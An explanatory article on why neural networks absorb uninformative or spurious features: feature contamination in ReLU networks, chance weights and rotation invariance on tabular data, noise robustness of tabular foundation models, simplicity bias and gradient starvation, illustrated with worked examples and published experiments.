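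3. The background strengths are positive in training, so the weight grows in the positive direction, whichever class the neuron prefers.
4. At test time the background strengths are negative. They lower the total input to the neuron, and with it the neuron's output. If the total falls below zero, the neuron switches off and the core signal is lost too.

Suppose a core feature $s$ equals $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and a coin toss sets the brightness of the border, $z$, to 0 (mid-grey) or 1 (white). A neuron with output weight 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(us + vz)$ and starts with $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0$, so it is on for cats and off for dogs.

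Cats make up half of the data and their average border brightness is 0.5, so the push on $v$ is $\tfrac12\times 0.5 = 0.25$. Dogs would contribute $-0.25$ if the neuron were on for them. The push on $u$ is $\tfrac12\times 1 = 0.5$. With a step size of 0.1, twelve steps bring $u$ to 0.7 and $v$ to 0.3. Cats with white borders now score 1, so their loss is zero. Cats with mid-grey borders continue to raise $u$, but their $z$ is 0, so they don't change $v$. Training stops at $u = 1$ and $v = 0.3$.

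A mirror-image neuron with output weight $-1$ learns to detect dogs in the same way, and the complete network is

$$h(s,z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+0.3z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s+0.3z).$$

| Score | $z=1$ | $z=0$ | $z=-1$ | $z=-2$ | $z=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dog | −1.3 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |

A white border makes the network more confident about both animals, although it is no evidence for either. Changing the border from mid-grey to white never changes the predicted class, so the flip rate within the training range is zero. At $z=-4$ both neurons are off, so the network gives the same output for a cat and a dog. No border could be that dark, but an image has many background features, and their effects add up if they shift together. Positive shifts do no harm here because the score of a cat rises to 2 and stays there, so a range-shift test that only made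 the border brighter would miss the problem.

### The theorems on activation, weights and risk

The formal results describe what happens with high probability when the number of features is large. Let $d_0$ be the number of patterns, core and background together, and $d$ the larger number of input dimensions. Zhang and colleagues prove three things about the ReLU network:

- **Activation.** After enough training, a constant fraction of the neurons are on for their preferred class with probability $1 - O(1/\sqrt{d_0})$. The probability that they are on for the other class tends to zero.
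- **Learned weights.** In a constant fraction of the neurons, the total weight on the core patterns (each multiplied by its average strength) reaches a constant size, with the sign of the preferred class. The corresponding total for the background patterns is positive and also of constant size, up to logarithmic factors.
- **Risk.** The expected loss on training-like data tends to zero. On the shifted data, the worst-case expected loss stays at a constant size, again up to logarithmic factors.

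The last result has two limitations. The logarithmic factors allow the loss on shifted data to shrink slowly as the number of features grows. Hinge loss is also positive for any score below 1, so a correct but less confident prediction still adds to the loss. In the border example, a cat at $z=-1$ has a loss of 0.3 but still gets the right label.

The theorems allow for weight decay. In the border example, weight decay would eventually remove $v$, because cats with mid-grey borders require $u = 1$ anyway, which makes $v$ unnecessary. With many background features, however, weight decay keeps some weight on the background. The total strength of these features is rarely close to zero, so a positive weight on them helps nearly every example reach a score of 1. Weight decay favours small weights, and the smallest set of weights that achieves this uses both the background and the core.

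### Why the effect vanishes in a linear network

If the identity function replaces ReLU, every neuron responds to every example. In the border example, cat images then raise $v$ by 0.25 and dog images lower it by 0.25, so it does not change. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the linear version of their network, every weight on a background pattern stays below about $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is the typical size of the random starting weights, so the background weights may persist but don't build up.

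Simulations matched both results. Zhang and colleagues used 32 core features, 32 background features, 256 input dimensions and 256 neurons. In the ReLU network, the training loss quickly approached zero while the loss on shifted data stayed high, and the weights on both core and background features grew. The linear network did well on both training and shifted data and did not accumulate background weights. The networks differed in the same way when they had to output the strengths of the core features instead of a class, so the effect is not limited to classification.

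A further set of simulations relaxed several assumptions together. The classes now differed in how far their core features lay from the origin, so no linear function could separate them. Both layers were trained, the neurons had biases, and the optimiser was AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Background weights grew with all four activation functions tested (ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh). When the activation function is smooth, its slope replaces the on/off condition in the gradient, and the pushes from the two classes fail to cancel if that slope differs between them.

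### Whether the nonzero mean explains the difference

In the contamination data, the label flips the sign of the core features, so relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated. This is the main assumption behind the shrinkage theorem of Beneventano and colleagues. The two results therefore agree about linear networks and differ only when the activation function is nonlinear.

For ReLU networks, the average value of the background feature turns out to be crucial. Write $\mu_j$ for the mean of $z_j$ and $A$ for the product $\mathbf{1}_{h(x)\le 1}\,\mathbf{1}_{w_k\cdot x\ge 0}$. The push on the background weight then splits into two terms:

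$$a_k\,\mu_j\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,A\,] \;+\; a_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,A\,(z_j-\mu_j)\big].$$

The first term, the feature's mean multiplied by the imbalance between the classes, drives contamination. The second term is zero as long as no neuron has any weight on the feature, because neither the score nor the neuron's state then depends on $z_j$. If the feature also averages zero, both terms are zero, so the weights on it stay at zero. For example, if we subtract 0.5 from the border brightness, so that it is $-0.5$ or $0.5$, $v$ stays at zero.

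The systematic push therefore needs both a nonlinear activation function and a nonzero mean, and it can occur even when the feature is independent of the label. A small ReLU example by Beneventano and colleagues meets both conditions. It has two training points with large, opposite relevant inputs and identical small, positive irrelevant inputs, and the target is the absolute value of the sum of the relevant inputs. Each neuron is active for only one of the points, so the irrelevant weights shrink in the neurons active for one point and grow by a similar amount in those active for the other.

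*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation for two-layer networks, including ReLU ones, whose inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero. In these networks, the average gradient along the irrelevant directions is a matrix times the weights already in those directions, with no separate term like the one containing $\mu_j$. With enough weight decay, those weights shrink towards zero. For ReLU networks, the paper's theorem requires a decay strength of more than about $0.97/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons.

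Too little weight decay is unlikely to explain the contamination result, since Zhang and colleagues' theorems allow stronger decay than this in large networks. But the comparison is rough because the two papers use different loss functions and training lengths. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) also assumes zero-mean inputs, as is common in this area. Guarantees that rely on this assumption do not cover background features that are always positive.

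A zero mean does not guarantee that the weights shrink either, because the second term can enlarge existing weights. This is why Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues need weight decay. The split above also implies that centring the background features should remove most of the effect, but this remains to be checked. Zhang and colleagues' simulations do not test it because they drew uncentred training strengths, between 0 and 1.

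Adding a bias to each neuron does not solve the problem. The push on the bias is $a_k\,\mathbb{E}[yA]$, and the first term above is $\mu_j$ times this, so the bias and the background weight grow together. This is consistent with the simulations in which neurons had biases.

Centring the inputs helps only the first layer. The output of a ReLU neuron is never negative, so a background feature that an early layer detects usually has a positive mean when it reaches the next layer. Contamination could therefore occur in deeper layers even if the inputs are centred.

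### Evidence from image networks

Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in a deep network by padding CIFAR-10 photographs with brick-red pixels and resizing them back to their original size. They trained one 32-layer convolutional network on these images and another on the originals, then generated pictures of the patterns that channels in a late layer respond to. The pictures from the network trained on padded images contained noticeably more red.

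This evidence is suggestive but limited. The padding seems to have been the same red in every image, so it is closer to a constant feature than to an uninformative one. The comparison is also purely visual. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often predictions change when the padding changes colour, so the pictures show that the network encodes red but not how much its predictions depend on it.

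Their larger experiments use CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on a huge and varied collection of captioned pictures, and which performs unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of image. For each of several versions of CLIP, Zhang and colleagues trained a student model with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of every training image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's representations and tested it on ordinary ImageNet images and on five shifted test sets, which included sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions.

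| Architecture | ImageNet, teacher | ImageNet, student | Shifted sets, teacher | Shifted sets, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The three ResNet students nearly matched their teachers on ordinary images but were 8 to 12 percentage points worse on the shifted sets. Ordinary networks trained on ImageNet labels did worse still. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more accurate each model was on shifted images than ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. The students' advantage was only about half of CLIP's.

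Spurious correlations could still explain the remaining gap, although Zhang and colleagues argue that they cannot, because any such correlations in the teacher's representation should affect teacher and student alike. A student matches its teacher only on ImageNet images, where it may be able to predict part of the teacher's representation from features that merely accompany the ones the teacher uses. If cows usually stand on grass, a student could use the grass to reproduce what the teacher computes from the cow. The student would then fail on a cow at the beach while the teacher succeeded. The experiment shows that copying a good representation on limited data is not enough for robustness, but several mechanisms could be responsible.

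Some measurements inside the networks fit the contamination explanation more specifically. Zhang and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation for the class that activated it most with its average over all classes. This difference was larger in trained students than in random networks, and it fell on shifted images, as expected if background shifts lower the activations. But neurons in the later blocks of the ResNet and in every block of the vision transformer already responded unequally to different classes before training. Unequal activation alone is therefore weak evidence that training has contaminated a network's features.

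### A conjecture about diverse pre-training

If contamination is common, the robustness of models like CLIP needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that training on sufficiently diverse data leaves uncorrelated features in the representation but makes them *linear*. Each feature would then have its own direction that adds to the others, so a later classifier could give an uncorrelated feature a weight of zero without losing the core features.

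Their preliminary evidence comes from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained classifiers on the first three styles and tested them on sketches. Classifiers using one of two CLIP representations scored 91.6% and 85.7% on the sketches, compared with 76.5% for a network trained only on PACS. A linear classifier could also identify an image's style more reliably from the CLIP representations, with error rates of 0.06% and 0.19%, compared with 1.02% for the PACS-only network.

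The better representations thus retained more information about the irrelevant feature, as the conjecture predicts. However, style could be read almost perfectly from the ordinary network too, and being able to read a feature does not show that it is separate from the others. Zhang and colleagues also found that more neurons were active in an early block of CLIP than in its student. They expected this if different features use different neurons, but other differences between the two models could also explain it.

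Later work makes the second half of the conjecture, which links linearity to generalisation, more plausible. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined whether image models can recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a known shape in a colour it never had in training. Models that did this well had highly linear representations of the concepts. The paper also proves that if a representation is exactly linear, two combinations for each concept value are enough to generalise perfectly to the rest. Testing the first half of the conjecture would require training the same network on more and less diverse data and measuring whether diversity separates uncorrelated features from the core ones.

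## The cost of uninformative features when data is limited

Limited data causes a different problem from feature contamination, which can occur however much data a network has. In a finite training set, an uninformative feature nearly always correlates slightly with the label by chance. A model that fits the training data closely uses this correlation, which is absent from new data.

### The size of a chance weight

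Suppose a linear regression includes an uninformative feature $z$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the target contains random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $z$ happens to be uncorrelated with the other features in the training data, its fitted weight is

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

The $n$ terms in the numerator are positive or negative at random, so they mostly cancel and leave a sum of about $\sigma s\sqrt n$. The denominator is about $n s^2$. The typical size of the weight is therefore

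$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt n},$$

which statisticians call its standard error. The weight goes to zero with ample data, but only slowly: a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many examples.

With $\sigma = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the weight on $z$ is about 1. In training, $z$ rarely moves more than 0.2 from its mean, so it rarely changes predictions by more than 0.2, which is hard to notice against noise of 1. If $z$ later takes the value 5, the prediction moves by 5. A feature with a standard deviation of 1 would get a weight of only about 0.1, so the same change would move the prediction by 0.5. Within the training range, each feature typically moves predictions by $\sigma/\sqrt n = 0.1$, so the two look equally harmless. Dividing $z$ by its standard deviation doesn't help, because the weight falls to 0.1 but the value 5 becomes 50.

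Within the training range, the added error comes from having many irrelevant features. If a regression's only inputs are $d$ normally distributed irrelevant features, and it is fitted to $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, they add $d\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$ to the average squared error on new data. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, ten features add 0.11, fifty add about 1 and ninety add 10.

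An L2 penalty adds $\lambda w^2$ to the total squared error and acts much like weight decay. It adds $\lambda$ to the denominator of $\hat w$. In the example, $\sum z_i^2$ is about 1, so a penalty of $\lambda = 9$ cuts the weight from 1 to 0.1. For a core feature with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of squares is about 100, so the feature keeps 92% of its weight. But rescaling all the features to a standard deviation of 1 beforehand, as is common, makes the penalty shrink all their weights by the same 8%, whether or not the features matter.

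### Rotation invariance and the number of examples needed

Ng (2004) showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that a learning procedure that cannot favour particular input columns can need many more training examples. He called a procedure rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged, or leaves their distribution unchanged if the procedure involves chance. A rotation replaces columns such as age and weight with mixtures of the two, so an invariant procedure cannot treat single columns as more plausible causes of the label than mixtures.

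A standard fully connected network is such a procedure. Its first layer computes sums $w\cdot x$, and rotating both the weights and the inputs by $M$ leaves these sums unchanged, since $(Mw)\cdot(Mx) = w\cdot x$. The gradient for $w$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it rotates with them, and weight decay only changes the length of $w$. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, a rotated set of starting weights is as likely as the original. Training on rotated data therefore produces a rotated copy of a network that training on the original data was equally likely to produce. The argument is exact for plain gradient descent but not for AdamW, which uses a separate step size for each weight.

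In some problems with $d$ features, the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant procedure, there is a problem of this kind where the procedure needs a number of examples at least proportional to $d/\varepsilon$ to reliably get its error rate below $\varepsilon$. Roughly, a procedure that does equally well on every rotated version of a problem must be able to find the relevant direction anywhere in $d$-dimensional space, which takes more examples as $d$ grows.

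With an L1 penalty, which is proportional to $|w|$ instead of $w^2$, the number of examples logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with $d$. An L2 penalty pulls a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, but an L1 penalty pulls equally hard regardless of the weight's size. If the evidence for a feature is weaker than this pull, its weight becomes exactly zero.

The logarithm arises because the largest chance correlation grows slowly with the number of irrelevant columns. With $d$ irrelevant columns and $n$ examples, it is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$, or about 0.37 for 1,000 columns and 100 examples. A column with a correlation of 0.8 therefore stands out. With a million irrelevant columns, 200 examples would keep the largest chance correlation at the same level.

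A decision tree also benefits from examining columns separately. At each step it compares splits on single columns, such as whether age is above 40, and picks the one that best separates the labels. An irrelevant column affects the tree only if, by chance, one of its splits separates the labels best. Trees are not rotationally invariant, because rotating the data turns a boundary at age 40 into a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many small splits.

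Ng compared the two penalties on simulated data with 100 training examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. As irrelevant features were added, logistic regression's error rate stayed very low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing, with the L2 penalty. The L1 penalty was also clearly better with three relevant features. These experiments did not include neural networks, and the theorem guarantees only that some hard problem exists, so neither result predicts how much accuracy a network will lose to irrelevant features on an ordinary tabular dataset.

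### Noise columns in real tables

For several years, the main evidence on tabular data came from *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022). They assembled 45 datasets, limited most training sets to 10,000 rows, and tried about 400 combinations of settings per dataset for each type of model. Methods that combine many decision trees beat neural networks no matter how many combinations were tried.

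To find out why, they altered the 15 classification datasets that had only numerical columns (5 to 54 per dataset). They first ranked the columns by importance and removed the least important. Removing up to half barely affected the accuracy of boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors. Trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so many of those columns were uninformative rather than duplicates of others.

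Removing these columns narrowed the gap between trees and a ResNet (here, a fully connected network with shortcut connections between layers), while adding columns of random noise widened it. The effect of adding noise is easier to interpret, because removing columns also discards some useful information. A transformer that first converts each column into its own vector, which breaks rotation invariance, was less affected by uninformative columns than the ResNet.

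Grinsztajn and colleagues then randomly rotated the datasets. The ResNet's accuracy stayed about the same while the other models' accuracy fell, which reversed the ranking and put the ResNet first, the transformer second and the trees last. When they removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the other models lost less accuracy. This supports Ng's explanation, because a rotation mixes uninformative columns into all the others, so the trees can no longer leave them out.

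The effect can be much larger when the useful signal is rare. Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, searched simulated particle collisions for 772 signal events among about 120,000 background events. The training labels showed only whether an event came from this mixed sample or from one of pure background. The score was the share of signal events found, divided by the square root of the share of background events wrongly selected, so random guessing scores at most 1.

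With four physical features, boosted trees reached a score of 15 and a network did less well. Adding five columns of random noise cut the network's best score to below 4, while the boosted trees still beat guessing with 50 noise columns. Rotating the four original features halved the boosted trees' best score but lowered the network's by only about 2. Random forests and an older kind of boosted tree were less robust to noise, losing much of their performance with ten noise columns.

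A fully connected network's disadvantage can vary with the amount of training data and the starting weights. When Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the limit on training rows from 10,000 to 50,000, the network's gap with trees usually seemed to narrow, though few of their datasets were large enough to check. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) gave each first-layer neuron nonzero starting weights on only a few randomly chosen inputs, which breaks rotation invariance. They also made the networks very wide so that some neurons would start with a useful combination of inputs.

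In an artificial task where the label depended on a combination of a few input bits, widening the network and starting with sparse weights each reduced the number of examples needed. On Grinsztajn and colleagues' classification datasets, wider networks nearly always did better. Sparse starting weights sometimes helped, especially with small training sets, and some of the resulting networks beat carefully tuned random forests. Edelman and colleagues describe these tabular experiments as preliminary.

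### Models pre-trained on many tables

The networks discussed so far are trained from scratch on each table, so they can learn which columns matter only from that table's rows. A tabular foundation model first learns from many other tables. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on about nine million artificial tables. Given a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows together, the transformer predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

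When Hollmann and colleagues added uninformative columns, made by shuffling copies of existing ones, the first version of TabPFN and a small fully connected network lost accuracy, while the accuracy of boosted trees stayed roughly constant. The researchers attributed TabPFN's drop to the artificial tables it was trained on, which had not included many uninformative columns.

A later version, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), was very robust to the same kind of added column. It was trained on roughly 100 million tables from randomly generated networks of causes and effects. Some of these networks had disconnected parts, which produced columns unrelated to the label. The new version also keeps a separate vector for every cell and passes information along rows and down columns, whereas the first TabPFN combined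 each row into a single vector at the start.

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on artificial tables with 1,500 training rows and two informative columns. As they added random columns, raising the total from 4 to 512, the model's ROC-AUC (the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one) stayed high and stable. The two informative columns also continued to receive the most attention inside the model. In a table with 14 random columns, performance held up even when they flipped 35% of the training labels.

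Pre-training could produce this behaviour because it scores the model on hidden labels. If the model relies on a chance correlation in a table's labelled rows, its predictions for the other rows get worse. Training on millions of tables therefore favours a general procedure that ignores columns with only weak evidence of a link to the label.

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, worked out the ideal procedure for a simple family of linear problems with $d$ uncorrelated columns, of which $k$ matter. If $c_j$ is the ordinary fitted weight on column $j$, the best estimate of the true weight is

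$$\lambda\,q_j\,c_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the probability, given the labelled rows, that column $j$ matters, and $\lambda$ is a shrinkage factor that is the same for every column.

Suppose exactly one column in ten matters, its true weight typically has a size of about 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 rows. Let $q_j$ be the probability that column $j$ is the one that matters. If one column has a fitted weight of 0.5 and the other nine have 0.1, the typical size of a chance weight, then $q_j$ is above 0.9999 for the first and below 0.00001 for each of the others, so the chance weights shrink almost to zero. If the first column's fitted weight is only 0.2, its $q_j$ is about 0.33 and each of the others has about 0.07. Even a model that has learned how to weigh evidence from pre-training can't reliably identify the column that matters when the table contains too little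 evidence.

A model's architecture matters as well as its training tables. Zhao and colleagues compared TabPFN v2, the 2025 version, with TabDPT, a foundation model that combines each row into one vector. They added up to seven uninformative columns per original column to 42 real regression datasets. The median fall in $R^2$, the share of variation a model explains, was 0.0713 for TabDPT and 0.0014 for TabPFN v2. Shuffling one added column in the test rows also changed TabDPT's predictions more than TabPFN v2's on all 42 datasets.

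These two models also differ in their training data, so Zhao and colleagues trained small versions of both architectures on identical artificial tasks. When only one column in twenty was relevant, the row-based model's predictions were much further from the ideal ones than the other model's. When all the columns mattered, so that the ideal procedure shrinks every weight equally, the difference nearly disappeared.

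Tables with far more columns than rows remain a harder case. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) describes existing models of this kind as unsuited to more than 500 columns and extends them with further pre-training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports good results on six datasets with 102 to 322 rows and 1,117 to 22,215 columns, where conventional tree methods tend to overfit the noise.

Hu and Ghelichi tested TabPFN only on artificial data, did not compare it with other types of model, and did not use tables close to both its row limit and its column limit. Their study also could not separate the effect of the training tables from that of the architecture, and they call their explanation speculative.

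They also did not move a noise column outside its training range. Zhao and colleagues' shuffling test likewise used only values already in the table. Values outside the training range matter because TabPFN v2 divides each column by its standard deviation in the labelled rows. If a column barely varied in those rows, this division magnifies any later shift.

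## Why networks prefer some predictive features to others

A spurious feature helps a network predict the training labels, so training usually increases the network's reliance on it. When several features are predictive, the network's reliance on each depends partly on how well that feature predicts the label. But networks often rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when another is more predictive.

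### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties *predictivity* and *availability*. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples whose label it indicates correctly. The spurious border in the earlier cat and dog example has a predictivity of 95%. A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Features tend to be more available if they have larger values, cover more pixels or need less computation.

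The most accurate in-distribution classifier may use a spurious feature, as with the surgical ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the in-distribution loss.

Hermann and colleagues therefore compared networks with the best possible classifier. They generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, which tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The core feature's sign indicated the correct class 90% of the time. They multiplied each number by a scale factor and spread it across 100 inputs. For each network, they scored how much more closely its decisions followed the shortcut feature than the core feature, then subtracted the best possible classifier's score.

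When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. When a shortcut feature was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to cause it.

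Hermann and colleagues also analysed an idealised, very wide ReLU network. Its output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the scale and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and 85% to $\mu = 1.04$, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than 1.24 times the other's. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

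Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and an image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds photographs, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than the best classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour raised this accuracy, which supports availability as the explanation.

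### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported an extreme version of this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A *linear* feature needs one piece, because one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1. In a *five-slab* feature, the two classes alternate across five separate ranges of values, so a classifier needs four pieces.

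Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. They rotated the data at random so that no feature corresponded to a single input. After training, they shuffled some features across the test examples and measured how well the network ranked one class above the other. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the score to 0.50, while shuffling all 49 slab features left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 slab features. When they removed the linear feature and retrained, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

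Preferring one of several perfect features does not reduce in-distribution accuracy, but the networks also preferred a less predictive one. In another dataset, the linear feature was ambiguous for 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-slab features was perfect. The networks' test accuracy was about 94% to 95%. It stayed there when the researchers shuffled all the slab features, but fell to 50% when they shuffled the linear feature. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the ambiguous examples. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome.

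Shah and colleagues trained four standard image-network architectures on pictures that showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of the architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A three-slab feature helps to explain these results. Suppose a feature is 0 for every dog and either −1 or 1, equally often, for cats. It identifies the animal perfectly, but its average is zero for both animals, so a linear model gains nothing from it. To use it, a ReLU network has to combine neurons that respond to −1 with others that respond to 1. If the data also contain a linear feature, the network can use that feature to lower the loss from the first step, and the loss may be close to zero before the neurons needed for the three-slab feature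 have developed. Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, in which the weights on the linear feature grow large while those on a three-slab feature barely move from their starting values.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a broader family of data, in which the features are independent within each class. They proved that if exactly one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary and a wide enough gap, an infinitely wide network whose training converges will use only that feature. They also looked for similar behaviour on real data, and found that three directions in the input had most of the influence on a network trained on Waterbirds. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another image changed 6.8% of predictions, while replacing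 only the part inside them changed 36%. This shows that the network used a small part of its input, but not whether that part described the bird or the background.

### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen reached a less extreme conclusion. In their experiments with shape, texture and colour, described earlier, a probe on the untrained networks decoded colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. Training partly suppressed the irrelevant properties and made the relevant one easier to decode, unless the probe could already decode it perfectly.

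They then made two properties predict the label equally well, for instance by giving each type of shape its own colour. After training, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, training even made a property that predicted the label perfectly harder to read.

A readable property does not necessarily affect the output, so their experiment with strings of bits is more informative about reliance. Each input had 32 bits. Half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute, and the other half carried a hard feature based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The researchers kept the hard feature's predictivity at 90% and varied the easy feature's from 50% to 100%. To measure how much the network used each feature, they tested it on data in which the other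 feature no longer predicted the label.

When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, the network relied on the hard one. When the easy feature was 80% predictive, the network relied more on it, even though the hard one was still more predictive. Networks therefore don't always prefer the simpler feature, and how predictive it must be before they switch to it depends on the task. These networks were trained on only 256 examples, which probably put the XOR feature at a disadvantage.

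### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can displace others partly because learning it removes the errors from which a network would learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones.

Logistic regression with two features shows how it works. Let $y$ be $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. The core feature equals $y$, and the border feature equals $3y$, so both predict the label perfectly but the border has three times the scale. The model's score is $f = w_1 x_{\text{border}} + w_2 x_{\text{core}}$, which makes the margin $m = yf = 3w_1 + w_2$ for every example. With the usual loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

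$$\frac{3}{1+e^{m}} \;\text{ for } w_1, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \;\text{ for } w_2.$$

Both expressions shrink as the margin grows, whichever feature produced the margin. In the table, both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.01. For comparison, the second column gives the core weight in a model trained without the border.

| Steps | Core weight, no border | Core weight, with border | Push on core weight, with border |
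|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.18 | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 4.57 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

The core weight starts with the same gradient in both models. When the border is present, this gradient soon shrinks because the border already gives the right answer. The border weight is always three times the core weight, so the border supplies 90% of the score. After 1,000 steps, a cat with its usual border scores 4.57. The same cat with a dog's border scores −3.66, so the model labels it a dog.

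Without weight decay, the core weight keeps growing very slowly. Adding a penalty of $0.005\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss makes the starvation permanent. The core weight then ends at 3.36 without the border and 0.52 with it. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) use this kind of comparison to define starvation. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens in an idealised wide network when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

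Scale matters in this example because both features predict the class perfectly, so many pairs of weights fit the data, and training favors the feature with the larger scale. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models because the classes in their data overlapped. A linear model then has a single best solution, in which a smaller weight cancels out a feature's larger scale.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost exclusively. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

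They also trained networks on coloured digits, with labels that depended on whether the digit was below 5. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the gradient from fading, raised this to 68.4%. This network still used colour, but it had also learned enough about the digits' shapes to outweigh the effect of colour.

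This is good evidence that a strong feature can hold back the learning of a weaker one, but not that availability caused the original preference. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was more predictive in training, so a purely statistical learner would have favoured it too.

Starvation can also be useful. If the core feature is the strong one, it limits the learning of weaker spurious features in the same way, and the network may never rely on them.

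### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions of the kernel

A second explanation is that networks learn some patterns faster than others. The neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')$, measures how much a small training step on example $x'$ changes the output for example $x$. If the kernel is large for all pairs of photographs with red borders, correcting the output for one also changes the output for the others.

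The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that the network learns independently of one another. In the idealised case where the kernel stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the error along pattern $i$ shrinks as

$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the training time and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

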